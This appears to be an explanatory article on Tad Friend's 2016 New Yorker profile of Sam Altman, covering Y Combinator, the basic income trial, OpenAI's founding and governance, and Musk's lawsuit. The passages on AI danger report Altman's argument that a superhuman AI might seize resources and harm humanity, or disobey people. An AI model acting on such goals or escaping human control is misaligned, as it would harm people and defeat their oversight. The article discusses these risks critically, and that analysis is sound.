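# Tad Friend's 2016 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny"

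## The profile and its setting in 2016

"Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" is Tad Friend's long profile of the American entrepreneur and investor Sam Altman, published in The New Yorker in October 2016. Altman, then 31, was president of Y Combinator (YC), a company that gives young startups a little money and three months of guidance in return for a share of each. He was also co-chairman of OpenAI, a nonprofit artificial intelligence laboratory that was ten months old. He left Y Combinator in 2019 to run OpenAI full-time, and OpenAI later released the chatbot ChatGPT. The profile records what Altman said he wanted, and what people in Silicon Valley said about him, before he was famous elsewhere.

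The article went online on 3 October, the same day as one of the first news reports about it, Business Insider's *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help breaking humans out of the computer simulation* (2016). The print version appeared in the 10 October issue as "Adding a Zero" and ran to 13 pages, according to Lashinsky's Fortune column *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle* (2016). "Manifest destiny" was the nineteenth-century American slogan for the belief that the United States was bound to spread across the continent. Applied to an investor, the phrase suggests great reach but also possible harm to the people already there. The subtitle, which appears in getAbstract's subscriber summary *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*, doesn't mention OpenAI and is a question about whether Altman was repairing the world or trying to make Silicon Valley his own.

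Friend has been a staff writer at The New Yorker since 1998 and writes its "Letter from California", though he lives in Brooklyn. He had profiled the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen before Altman. In The Politic's *Interview with Tad Friend, Staff Writer for The New Yorker*, he said he likes to write about a person at the center of an activity that is itself at the center of a larger world, like Russian nesting dolls. In this profile, the layers are Altman, Y Combinator and Silicon Valley. The account below relies on quotations from the profile and reports of it in other publications, not on its full text.

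### How Y Combinator works

Y Combinator is an accelerator, a firm that takes in startups at the very beginning and tries to speed them up. It admits a group of them, called a batch, twice a year. It gives the founders cash and advice in exchange for equity, a share of the ownership. After three months the founders present their companies to investors at a "demo day", where venture capitalists decide whether to put in much larger sums. Most startups fail, but the model works if a few of them grow enormous, because a small share of an enormous company pays for all the others.

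Airbnb is the usual example. According to *Y Combinator known for picking winners* (2014), its founders were broke by late 2008 and selling cereal to support themselves. One of them recalled that they were close to quitting when Y Combinator accepted them.

Getting into Y Combinator had become much harder by the time Friend was reporting. When Altman applied in 2005, 60 startups competed for eight places, an acceptance rate of about 13%. Fortune's *Meet Y Combinator's new COO* (2015) reported 7,000 applicants and roughly 106 places for one batch ten years later, a rate of about 1.5%. By comparison, Stanford University accepted 5.1% of its applicants in 2014.

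Y Combinator had also begun to use software to help sift applications. Friend described a bot named Hal9000, after the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, was trained on earlier applications and on how those companies had fared. When Friend asked what the bot was looking for, Altman answered, "I have no idea," and added that this was the unsettling thing about neural networks (quoted in Gruber, 2023).

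Y Combinator was known outside the industry mainly for its results. Friend reported that eleven of its graduates were worth at least a billion dollars each, while the best of the rival accelerators had a handful of alumni worth hundreds of millions. He also cited a 2012 study of North American accelerators, which found that almost half had never produced a startup that later raised venture money. These figures are taken from Enterprise's *The guy refounding one of the world's greatest accelerators* (2016), an Egyptian business newsletter item that quotes the profile at length. getAbstract's summary gives a total value of $80 billion for the companies of 1,300 graduates.

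The value of a private startup is an estimate, usually based on what the latest investors paid for a small part of it, and nobody can spend it until the company sells or lists its shares. An accelerator that rejects more than 98 of every 100 applicants should also have strong graduates even if its teaching does nothing. The comparison with other accelerators is therefore good evidence that Y Combinator attracted and chose unusually promising companies, but much weaker evidence of how much its three months of advice added.

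### Altman's career to 2016

Altman studied computer science at Stanford for two years and dropped out in 2005 to work on Loopt, an app that let people share their location by phone. Loopt joined Y Combinator's first batch that summer. In March 2012 Green Dot (2012), a seller of prepaid debit cards, announced that it would buy the company for $43.4 million in cash. About $9.8 million of that was set aside to retain key employees, leaving about $33.6 million as the price of the company itself. Friend reported that Loopt's venture investors lost money. Altman came away with $5 million, according to a 2023 account of his career in Fortune, and used it to start an investment fund, Hydrazine Capital, with backing from the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Years later he still described the outcome as a failure. In 2014 Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston, two of Y Combinator's founders, were looking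 for someone to take over the firm, and they seem to have considered only Altman, who was 28. Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), a note posted six days before the profile went online, introduced him as the firm's president and as co-chairman of OpenAI. Nothing in this record is a great success of his own making. Y Combinator had already backed Airbnb and Dropbox when he took charge, and at 31 his standing rested mostly on what other people in the Valley thought he would do next.

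### OpenAI in October 2016

Altman, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk and several researchers had announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they worried about the dangers of AI. The laboratory had no product to sell. In June 2016 it published a list of goals. Friend wrote that its short-term goals included a household robot that could set and clear a table. A longer-term goal was a general AI system that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people that it is human.

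Friend wrote that AI "hardly seems almighty yet". His examples were Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had quickly taught to post racist abuse, and "Daddy's Car", a computer-written pop song in the style of the Beatles. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri were already common that autumn.

Gruber enjoyed the profile in 2016 and reread it in March 2023. He remembered OpenAI as "then new and mysterious" and the article as mostly about Y Combinator, but the OpenAI passages struck him on the second reading. The focus on Y Combinator made sense when Friend wrote the article, because Y Combinator had eleven years of investments that a reporter could count and compare. There was little to report about OpenAI except its founders' intentions, which were harder to check.

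### What a magazine profile can show

Friend has said that for a long piece he may spend four or five months reporting and another month writing. He warns his subjects that he will be around a lot, because people lower their guard if a reporter stays long enough. On The Creative Nonfiction Podcast he said that he might start with 1,500 facts, scenes and quotations he wants to use and end up using about half. He told The Politic that he thinks the pose of pure objectivity is false, and that a good story raises a question that the writer ideally never states. If he worked this way on the Altman profile, he left out hundreds of true details because they did not suit the story he had decided to tell.

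What stays in a profile of this sort is a mixture, and the parts of it deserve different amounts of trust.

Friend saw some of the profile's material firsthand, including a scene at Altman's dining table where Altman told the founders of a startup named Elucify not to worry about a competitor until it was beating them in the market. The scene is strong evidence of how Altman talked to founders, although he knew a reporter was listening. Altman's tone is harder to judge. After several days of interviews, Friend remarked that he had never seen Altman go to the bathroom, and Altman promised to go more often so that humans would not realize he was the AI. This reads as a joke, but a Big Think writer who retold it suggested, perhaps also as a joke, that Altman might not have been entirely kidding.

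The New Yorker checks quotations with the people who gave them, and its staff call the complaints of people who regret seeing their words in print "source remorse". So a reader can be fairly sure that Altman said what the profile quotes him as saying about himself. The checking does not establish whether he meant it or could do what he described. For example, he told Friend about the supplies he kept in case of a global disaster. When Business Insider asked about them by email within days of the profile's publication, he confirmed that he had them but said he kept them "for fun" and did not expect to use them. He sounded less serious in the email, and only Altman knows which account was closer to his real view.

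Altman's friends and colleagues are also sources. "I think his goal is to make the whole future," Graham told Friend. Graham's view is worth hearing because he knew Altman for more than a decade, but he also picked Altman to run Y Combinator, the firm he had founded, so in praising Altman he is also praising his own judgment. Enterprise attributes to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, the remark that the level of Y Combinator's ambition had gone up tenfold under Altman. That remark calls for similar but milder caution, since venture capitalists depend on a supply of good startups and have little reason to criticize in print the man who produces so many of them.

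The profile is weakest where Friend asserts things in his own voice without saying how he knows them. The best-known example involves the simulation hypothesis, the idea that the world we experience is a computer simulation. Friend wrote that many people in Silicon Valley had become obsessed with it, and that two technology billionaires had secretly engaged scientists to work on breaking humanity out. He named neither the billionaires nor the scientists, as Mic's *Tech billionaires are trying to develop a way to break us out* (2016) pointed out. He may well have had a good source, and the magazine's checkers may have spoken to that source, but readers can't tell.

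### The first reception

Most of the people who wrote about the profile that October liked it. Lashinsky called it "remarkable" and "a delightful read", though it took him about two weeks to finish. He said that a Fortune colleague, Nicholas Varchaver, considered it the most pleasurable business feature of its week. But Lashinsky also found it "maddening" that the profile devoted so many words to a 31-year-old futurist. He thought the ideas Altman proposed without irony, such as a stipend for everyone once robots do the work, made Silicon Valley both fascinating and tedious. He recommended the article to anyone who wanted to understand Silicon Valley "in all its glory (and all its pity)".

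Jordan Teicher, an editor at the marketing company Contently, called the profile "brilliant" in Lazauskas, Teicher and Baker's *Here's what you missed while your clown fear was getting way too real* (2016), a roundup of the staff's favorite reading. He argued that the profile sets up an implicit parallel. Technology investors fund the inventions that make workers obsolete, and Y Combinator, if it kept growing, might make those investors obsolete too. Teicher took this seriously as a forecast. It matches the second possibility in the profile's subtitle, the takeover of Silicon Valley. He thought Altman's power had so far been benevolent, but his notice, which was three short paragraphs long, gave no evidence for that.

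SFist, a San Francisco news site, mocked Altman as "a slightly stilted savant" who took such a long view that he sometimes seemed to overlook people and the present moment entirely. Its sharpest passage was about OpenAI, and Altman and Musk's belief that they had to protect the world from a technology they were helping to build. SFist saw this belief as self-flattery, since nobody has so vast a responsibility without also having vast power. That is a fair criticism of the tone, but it doesn't address whether the danger is real, because a vain person can be right about a risk. Enterprise was friendlier, but after quoting Graham on the whole future, its editors added that the startup Kool-Aid was "particularly sweet".

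News coverage focused on the simulation. Business Insider published a story on the first day, saying that the two billionaires were "apparently pouring money" into an escape. Three days later the Independent ran Griffin's *Tech billionaires convinced we live in the Matrix are secretly funding scientists* (2016). Friend had written that two people he did not name were engaging scientists. He gave no sums and did not say that either of them was convinced we live in a simulation.

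## Altman's plans to enlarge Y Combinator

The profile's print title, "Adding a Zero", fits Altman's plans for Y Combinator, though news coverage focused on the simulation. It describes his habit of taking an already ambitious plan and asking what it would look like at ten times the size. Altman was still thinking this way in January 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him what most limited Y Combinator's growth. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019), he answered that the firm would find "another 10x and then another 10x after that". He said it would someday fund "all the companies in the world, all the good ones at least", though he admitted he didn't know where the limits were.

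Altman wanted Y Combinator to back more startups of the kind it already funded, and to take on work that accelerators don't do, including long-term research and the design of new cities. He was also keen on hard-technology companies, whose main problem is scientific or industrial. He told Cowen that the next set of $100 billion startups might be in synthetic biology or nuclear fusion.

The case for these plans has three premises, though Altman didn't lay it out this way: a few companies produce most of the value, funding more startups finds more of those companies, and the network a firm builds by funding startups can also run research.

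### Funding more startups

The 2016 figures are consistent with a few companies producing most of the value, but they don't quite prove it. Y Combinator's graduates were worth $80 billion in total. Eleven of them were worth at least $1 billion each, so together they were certain to account for only $11 billion of that total.

Cowen pointed out that personal computers, the internet and mobile phones had each let small companies grow very fast. Without another such technology, he argued, there might not be enough huge successes to pay for all the failures. Altman agreed that venture capital relies on huge successes, and said the industry arose with software because an extra copy of a program costs nothing to make. But he was certain that a bigger wave was coming. He was right, although that wave, AI, came out of OpenAI, which never went through a Y Combinator batch. Y Combinator has since funded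 many companies that build on AI. In May 2026 its directory listed 1,441 AI startups among just over 5,000 companies (Y Combinator, 2026).

Admitting more companies would add little if the firm's partners already pick the best applicants reliably, but it would bring in some good ones if the partners now miss many. Altman thought the firm missed most of them when reading applications. About 25,000 companies applied each year, and the firm met perhaps 2,000 of them. He wanted to meet all 25,000 for ten minutes each. That would take about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work for one interviewer, which is a small expense for a firm whose best investments are worth billions.

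Altman was much more confident about the interviews themselves. As far as he knew, the firm had never made a big mistake about anyone it had interviewed. That record is hard to rely on. Altman also told Cowen that Y Combinator makes companies happen that otherwise wouldn't. If so, a founder whom the partners wrongly turned away may never have built the company that would have revealed the mistake.

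Altman also wanted Y Combinator to grow because a network of founders becomes more useful as more founders join. He complained that most venture firms tell their startups that this effect is all that matters but, because they don't want to work more, insist that their own firms are better small.

The share of big successes seems to have risen as Y Combinator grew, whereas it should have fallen if growth had diluted the batches. In 2016 the share was eleven of about 1,300 graduates, or less than 1%. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator now, wrote in *Changes at YC* (2023) that about 6 of every 100 startups in recent batches become worth a billion dollars. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because many of the 1,300 were still very young in 2016, and investors in a rising market pay more for the same company. Still, they give no sign that Y Combinator was running out of good startups to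 fund.

The firm did grow, but to about three times its 2015 rate rather than tenfold. In 2015 it was taking roughly 210 startups a year, in two batches of about 106. *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026* (Hamamoto, 2026) counted later batches from the public directory. Y Combinator ran two batches of 248 in 2024 and a smaller one that fall, then moved to four batches a year. It took 590 companies in 2024 and 621 in 2025. By late August 2026 it had taken 650 that year, with most of the fall batch still to be announced.

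Hard-technology companies are well represented in these batches. Industrial companies made up 54 of the 236 in the summer 2026 batch, including 23 in manufacturing and robotics and three in energy. Hamamoto found a median team size of two, even among founders who proposed to build robot factories or floating nuclear data centers. His counts start in 2024, so they can't show how much of this is due to Altman.

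Y Combinator also tried to grow by investing in its companies long after demo day, through a continuity fund that bought shares in mature startups. In March 2023 Tan called late-stage investing "a distraction from our core mission" and cut seventeen jobs. The firm would not raise another such fund, according to Clark and Woo in *Y Combinator to End Late-Stage Startup Fund, Lays Off Staff*.

### Research and new cities

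Altman started YC Research in October 2015. He wrote in *YC Research* (2015) that startups are badly suited to work that takes a very long time, addresses very open-ended questions or produces technology that no single company should own. In his comparison, startups are good at making a super-efficient piston engine but unlikely to fund the research that leads to a jet engine. He gave $10 million of his own money and said projects could last 25 years. He also promised not to reward researchers for "publishing lots of low-impact papers".

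Within nine months, the lab had several projects under way. Y Combinator announced OpenAI as the first affiliated group in December 2015. It put out a call for a basic income study in January 2016, and in May it announced the Human Advancement Research Community, a group led by computer scientist Alan Kay.

The cities project followed at the start of the summer. In *Y Combinator Wants to Build a City For the Future*, Morris (2016) quoted the Y Combinator partner Adora Cheung, who said the firm was seriously interested in building new cities and "we think we know how to finance it if everything else makes sense". The trade magazine BD+C reported that the project's goals were to cut housing costs by 90%, fit a city's laws into 100 pages and eventually produce a prototype city.

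Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Former Cheezburger Network CEO Joins City Design Research Project* that Ben Huh joined the project that October, the same month as the profile. Huh had built a company around viral websites, including one devoted to pictures of cats. The architecture site Archinect quoted his goal of an open and repeatable system for "rapid cityforming" and gave his term as six months. When Cowen asked in 2019 about charter cities, which are new cities with their own rules, Altman said the idea was cool and that people badly needed more affordable places to live, but he didn't mention his own firm's attempt. The notable projects listed in OpenResearch's *About us* don't include it either.

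YC Research separated from Y Combinator in 2020 and took the name OpenResearch. In a note added to Altman's launch post that June, Y Combinator said the lab had already run independently for several years. The firm also said it had become clear that it was "most helpful when working side by side with founders" and researchers in its batches. Three years later, Tan gave much the same reason for ending the late-stage fund.

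Y Combinator gave up on running research through its startup network after less than five years of a possible 25, but it was more successful at getting research started. Altman (2016) wrote in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* that more than 1,000 people applied to run the lab's basic income study, including tenured professors from Oxford, Columbia and Harvard. The job went to Elizabeth Rhodes, who was finishing her doctorate and had seen Altman's blog post while looking for work (Fortune, 2024). Her study is the largest finished project to come out of Altman's expansion, apart from OpenAI.

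### The argument for a basic income

In the passage Lashinsky quoted from the profile, Altman wanted to give everyone a basic income, a regular cash payment with no conditions, once robots do all the work. He thought the money would "free up that one person in a million who can create the next Apple".

This combines two claims, that people will need the money and that it will release rare talent. On the first, Altman wrote in *Basic Income* (2016) that technology would continue to eliminate traditional jobs while creating enormous new wealth, and that he was fairly confident the country would end up with some version of a basic income. The second claim applies Y Combinator's logic to a whole population: pay everyone a little, expect most of them to build nothing large, and rely on a few huge successes to cover the cost. Altman told Business Insider, for *The inside story of one man's mission*,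 that some people would coast while others built fortunes, that inequality would get "a lot, lot worse", and that society should prepare for trillionaires.

The two claims are independent and lead to different policies. If people need money because their jobs are gone, everyone who has lost a job should get it. If the aim is to find founders, it would be cheaper to look for likely ones and pay only them. Altman's call for researchers reflected both aims. He wanted to choose some recipients at random and others because they were "driven and talented" but came from poor backgrounds. Choosing people the second way is closer to awarding a scholarship than providing a basic income.

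If the one in a million is literal, a million stipends of $1,000 a month would cost $12 billion a year and fund one founder on average. Since Apple is worth trillions of dollars, this could still be a bargain, but only if the founder would have achieved nothing without the stipend. Altman told Cowen that successful founders are very rarely born in real poverty and tend to be fairly smart people from the upper middle class. That might mean that poverty holds back a lot of talent that cash could release, or that founders need something cash doesn't buy. Altman himself credited his parents' love and a great education, though he also thought a basic income would help more people get both.

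Cowen objected that a basic income might lead a country to admit fewer immigrants, because voters often hate the idea of immigrants getting free money. Altman said he found this the most sympathetic argument against a basic income, but that he would accept the tradeoff. That position fits awkwardly with his search for rare founders, because he estimated that only 5% of the founders he wanted were in the United States.

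### The cash trial

The first plan was a pilot paying 100 families in Oakland, California, between $1,000 and $2,000 a month, followed by a five-year study of thousands of people across the country. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial, which was shorter than the planned study. It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, with an average household income of about $29,900. A randomly chosen 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. Because the selection was random, later differences between the groups are good evidence of the larger payment's effects.

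The payments total $39.6 million over three years. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent* puts the total distributed at $45 million, with $14 million from Altman and $15 million from Twitter founder Jack Dorsey.

The first results appeared in July 2024, and Vivalt and colleagues revised the employment figures in January 2026. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group. Their labor market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower, and they earned about $1,800 a year less, not counting the transfers. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The researchers could rule out even small improvements in job quality. In 2016 Altman had asked whether people with a basic income would "sit around and play video games" or create new things. He had also said that nobody should pass moral judgment on how people spend their days.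 Recipients' leisure grew more than any other use of their time, but most of them kept working.

In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients' households spent at least $300 a month more, especially on housing, food and cars. The true figure is probably much higher, because people underreport spending in surveys. Recipients saved more but also borrowed more, so their net worth ended up about the same as the control group's. They reported higher well-being than the control group only in the first year.

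In July 2025 OpenResearch reported that parents who received the cash spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that the other members of a recipient's household together earned about $1,700 a year less, but were more likely to be in education or training. Any benefit from the training would come after the trial's data end.

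The results on starting businesses are the most relevant to Altman's claim about talent. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that by the third year 63% of recipients had an idea for a business, compared with 57% of the control group. But the effect on starting one was close to zero. Vivalt and colleagues could not rule out an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points, and the effect seemed to grow with time. The businesses were small. One recipient printed T-shirts, and another bought a vending machine for an apartment block.

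Black recipients did show a large difference. By the third year, 43% had started or helped to start a business at some point, against 34% of Black people in the control group. For women, the figures were 36% and 31%. OpenResearch's *Entrepreneurship* warns that these comparisons are exploratory and only suggestive, because the researchers did not correct for the number of subgroups they examined, so some differences will look large by chance. Recipients with higher incomes were also more likely to buy materials for a business, while poorer ones showed more interest in starting one. This suggests that $1,000 a month helps most when a person already has other money to add to it.

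The basic income trial cannot settle whether the money would free the founder of the next Apple. If one person in a million has that ability, the expected number is 0.001 among the 1,000 recipients and 0.002 in the control group, which is twice as large. A trial would need a million recipients to include one such person on average, and many millions to show whether the money had made a difference. Three years would also be too short to tell whether a company was the next Apple.

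The trial also provides little evidence about the other claim, that people will need the money once machines do the work. Rhodes told SUCCESS's *Unconditional Cash* that the research was "not connected in any way to AI or its effects on work". The payments supplemented wages when pay for low-income workers was rising fast, and everyone knew the payments would stop after three years. People who expect never to find a job again might use the money quite differently.

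OpenResearch, which still has Altman on its board, is preparing a study of cash in rural communities. It is also exploring whether access to AI tools, with some teaching, can narrow economic divides, according to its *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?*.

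## AI danger, the merge and who should decide

OpenAI began as an affiliate of the research arm that ran the basic income study, but Altman started it because he feared what AI might do. In a passage of the profile that SFist (2016) quoted, he named "A.I. that attacks us" as one of the ways the world might end. Musk told Friend that people should worry even though they "don't see killer robots marching down the street", according to Gruber. The two founders wanted to protect the world from AI by building a safe version before anyone built a dangerous one.

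Friend also wrote that Altman hoped for a machine that would discover a property of quantum physics or devise a new art form simply to satisfy "its own itch to know and to make". Such a machine would have goals, and Altman had already written about why a machine with goals could be deadly.

In a two-part blog post in early 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He argued that a machine could threaten people without hating them, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and people are already using many of those resources. He compared this to washing our hands to remove bacteria, which we don't hate but don't want in the way. He had also learned in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted, so a harmless-sounding goal gives little assurance of safety. He thought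 the danger was probably decades away.

At that point, Altman wanted governments to regulate AI by monitoring the groups closest to building superhuman AI, requiring safeguards such as computers cut off from any network, and paying for safety research. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to implement the rules he wanted for the first superhuman system, such as doing no harm to humanity.

### The case for building it first

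Within a few months Altman also had a plan to build the technology himself. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. In June he told Musk that their planned public letter on regulation should wait until the lab was under way. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

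Altman's argument has four premises:

1. Superhuman AI could destroy humanity, even without meaning to.
2. Nobody can stop people from developing it.
3. Whoever develops it first will have great influence over how it turns out.
4. A nonprofit founded by people who fear the technology would handle it better than Google.

It follows that such people should start a laboratory and try to win, but only if their entry doesn't make the danger worse. Altman gave no argument in the email that this condition holds. The usual objection is that another serious competitor speeds everyone up and leaves less time for safety work.

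There is good evidence that OpenAI competed hard from the start. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk in February 2016 that the lab had raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after it launched and asked them to ignore all counteroffers. Musk replied that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind", Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI (2024) published a July 2017 email in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, listed what the lab needed to build safe AGI, an AI system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. He wanted the best results in the field every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

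The founders replied that Google was already racing. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks there would have been no race without OpenAI. But even a technology that nobody can stop may arrive earlier if more people work on it, which leaves less time for safety research. Nobody can say how much of that time was lost because of OpenAI, if any.

A related objection concerned OpenAI's promise to spread its technology widely. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within a week of OpenAI's launch, imagined every household receiving instructions for a cheap nuclear device that explodes if the builder makes a mistake. Altman's answer, in an interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, was that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors", much as most people restrain the few bad ones. That might work against someone misusing an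 obedient AI, but it doesn't help if the AIs don't obey, which was the danger Altman had described on his blog.

Sutskever privately conceded part of the point in January 2016, when he wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that open publication could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system if AI improved very suddenly. He said OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

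### The merge

Altman thought people might live with superhuman AI through what he called the merge, the joining of human beings and machine intelligence. In the 2015 blog post he described it as the most optimistic long-term possibility, and by the time of the profile he believed it had begun. Without a merge, he told Friend, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", a line that Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes. He also said that "we need to level up humans", because our descendants would either conquer the galaxy or end consciousness in the universe forever.

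"The merge" covers several different things. The mildest is dependence on devices. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that the merge had begun a few years earlier, with phones telling us what to do and social media feeds determining how we feel. He also mentioned electrodes in the brain and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". In the profile, he called uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of a person's mind, the "full-on-crazy version" and said, "I'd love that."

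Someone with a phone can put it down, and someone with an implant is still a living human being. After an upload there may be no living body, and it is an open question whether the copy is the same person. Truthdig argues that Altman really means uploading and calls him a "pro-extinctionist", someone who wants posthuman beings to replace humanity. The profile does show that he liked the idea of uploading, but the charge goes too far. In Altman's essay, humanity fades away as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" if people fail to find a successful merge.

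Altman argues for the merge by saying that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it would be better to have "one team". But people are already one species, and they fight constantly. Merging with a system also doesn't settle who controls it, because somebody else could own and change the software that an implant or an uploaded mind runs on. Truthdig asks why the billionaires who control such systems would let everyone else merge, and imagines autocrats torturing digital people who cannot die.

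Altman's first example supports the objection. He wrote that phones "control us" and that the algorithms behind them optimize for what their creators choose, and he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. If that is a merge, it has given the companies more power over their users.

Altman has since co-founded a company around the idea, Merge Labs, which is developing a brain-computer interface, a device that lets people control computers with their thoughts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reported that OpenAI joined a first funding round of about $250 million in January 2026. OpenAI put in the largest amount, according to Gülen's *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (2026), and Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound rather than surgery. OpenAI said it invested because such interfaces could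 give people "a more direct way to express intent", according to TechInformed. A faster connection might help people keep up with AI, but it wouldn't give them any say over what the AI does.

### The promise of an elected board

In the profile, Altman told Friend that OpenAI was working out how "wide swaths of the world" could vote for the members of a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" *Sam Altman, then and now*, a short post by the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes the passage in full.

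Sixteen months earlier, in an email to Musk on 24 June 2015, Altman had proposed a much narrower governance structure of five people: Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". He added that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the governance board. Musk replied, "Agree on all." By November the plan was a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would themselves elect two outsiders. Any technology that might endanger humanity would need the board's approval before release.

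The two ideas have little in common beyond the phrase "governance board". An elected board would also have been very hard to set up. OpenAI would have had to decide who could vote, how to keep governments from rigging the result, and whether the representatives could block a release or only object to it. Altman doesn't address any of this in the quoted remarks.

In *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a 2023 New York magazine profile, Altman recalled a listener who came to a talk afraid that OpenAI would choose AI's values for everyone. The listener left more nervous after learning that Altman meant to "let the world make these decisions".

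OpenAI has never held such an election or published a design for one. Instead, it made promises about its own conduct, asked the public for advice and set up committees of directors.

The first of these was the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity and promised not to help anyone concentrate power unduly. That makes OpenAI something like a trustee, and the beneficiaries of a trust usually can't vote the trustee out. The charter also contained a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-minded project and help it if that project came close to AGI first. The clause is unrelated to the idea of merging brains with machines.

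That clause soon conflicted with OpenAI's need for money. According to OpenAI, its research in early 2017 showed that it would need billions of dollars for computing, so in 2019 it created a capped-profit company inside the nonprofit, and Microsoft invested. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman reported that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic, had put the charter clause at the top of his safety demands. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he said, as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*.

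OpenAI came closest to the 2016 promise in May 2023, almost seven years after Altman described the plan to Friend. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behavior of AI systems, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a process for this. That month OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic decisions about AI. OpenAI said it didn't intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

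The existing board turned out to have less power than it had on paper. It fired Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats. However its members are chosen, a board is a weak check if it can't enforce its most important decision.

In May 2024 OpenAI formed a safety and security committee to advise the board, and Altman was one of the four directors on it. Marcus compared the announcement with the 2016 quotation and asked, "What happened to the wide swaths of the world?" The criticism was fair, although Altman left the committee that September.

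In 2016 democracy had meant to Altman that outsiders would vote on what OpenAI did, but by July 2024 he was using "democratic" to argue that companies from democratic countries should stay ahead. In an op-ed that month, reported by Fortune (2024), he wrote that finding "the right decision-making body" was important, and he pointed to the organization that coordinates internet addresses as a possible model. But his main point was that "democratic AI has a lead over authoritarian AI" because the American system had empowered companies to build it.

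### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI next tried to change who controlled the company. In April 2025, legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees objected in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They argued that the plan would move control of AGI from a charity to a business, and that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, not to build it. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It also sought advice from an outside commission, which had no power to overrule anyone.

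The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the for-profit company. OpenAI says the foundation still controls the company because it can appoint and remove the company's directors. It also says the stake makes the foundation one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. But according to the 2026 profile, all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so almost everyone with the power to remove the company's directors is one of them.

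Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from nonprofit to business went before a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk, who had given $38 million in OpenAI's early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. According to its own timeline, Musk agreed in summer 2017 that it needed a for-profit arm, then demanded majority ownership and absolute control, and OpenAI refused.

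On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, since the three-year time limit had run out (Fortune, 2026). It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in a breach or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

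OpenAI won the case, but the verdict doesn't vindicate the restructuring, and neither of Musk's claims was about an elected board. Altman testified that he and his co-founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". That explains why they refused Musk, but it leaves open how many people would be enough. Altman's answer in June 2015 had been five people.

### Altman's position in 2026

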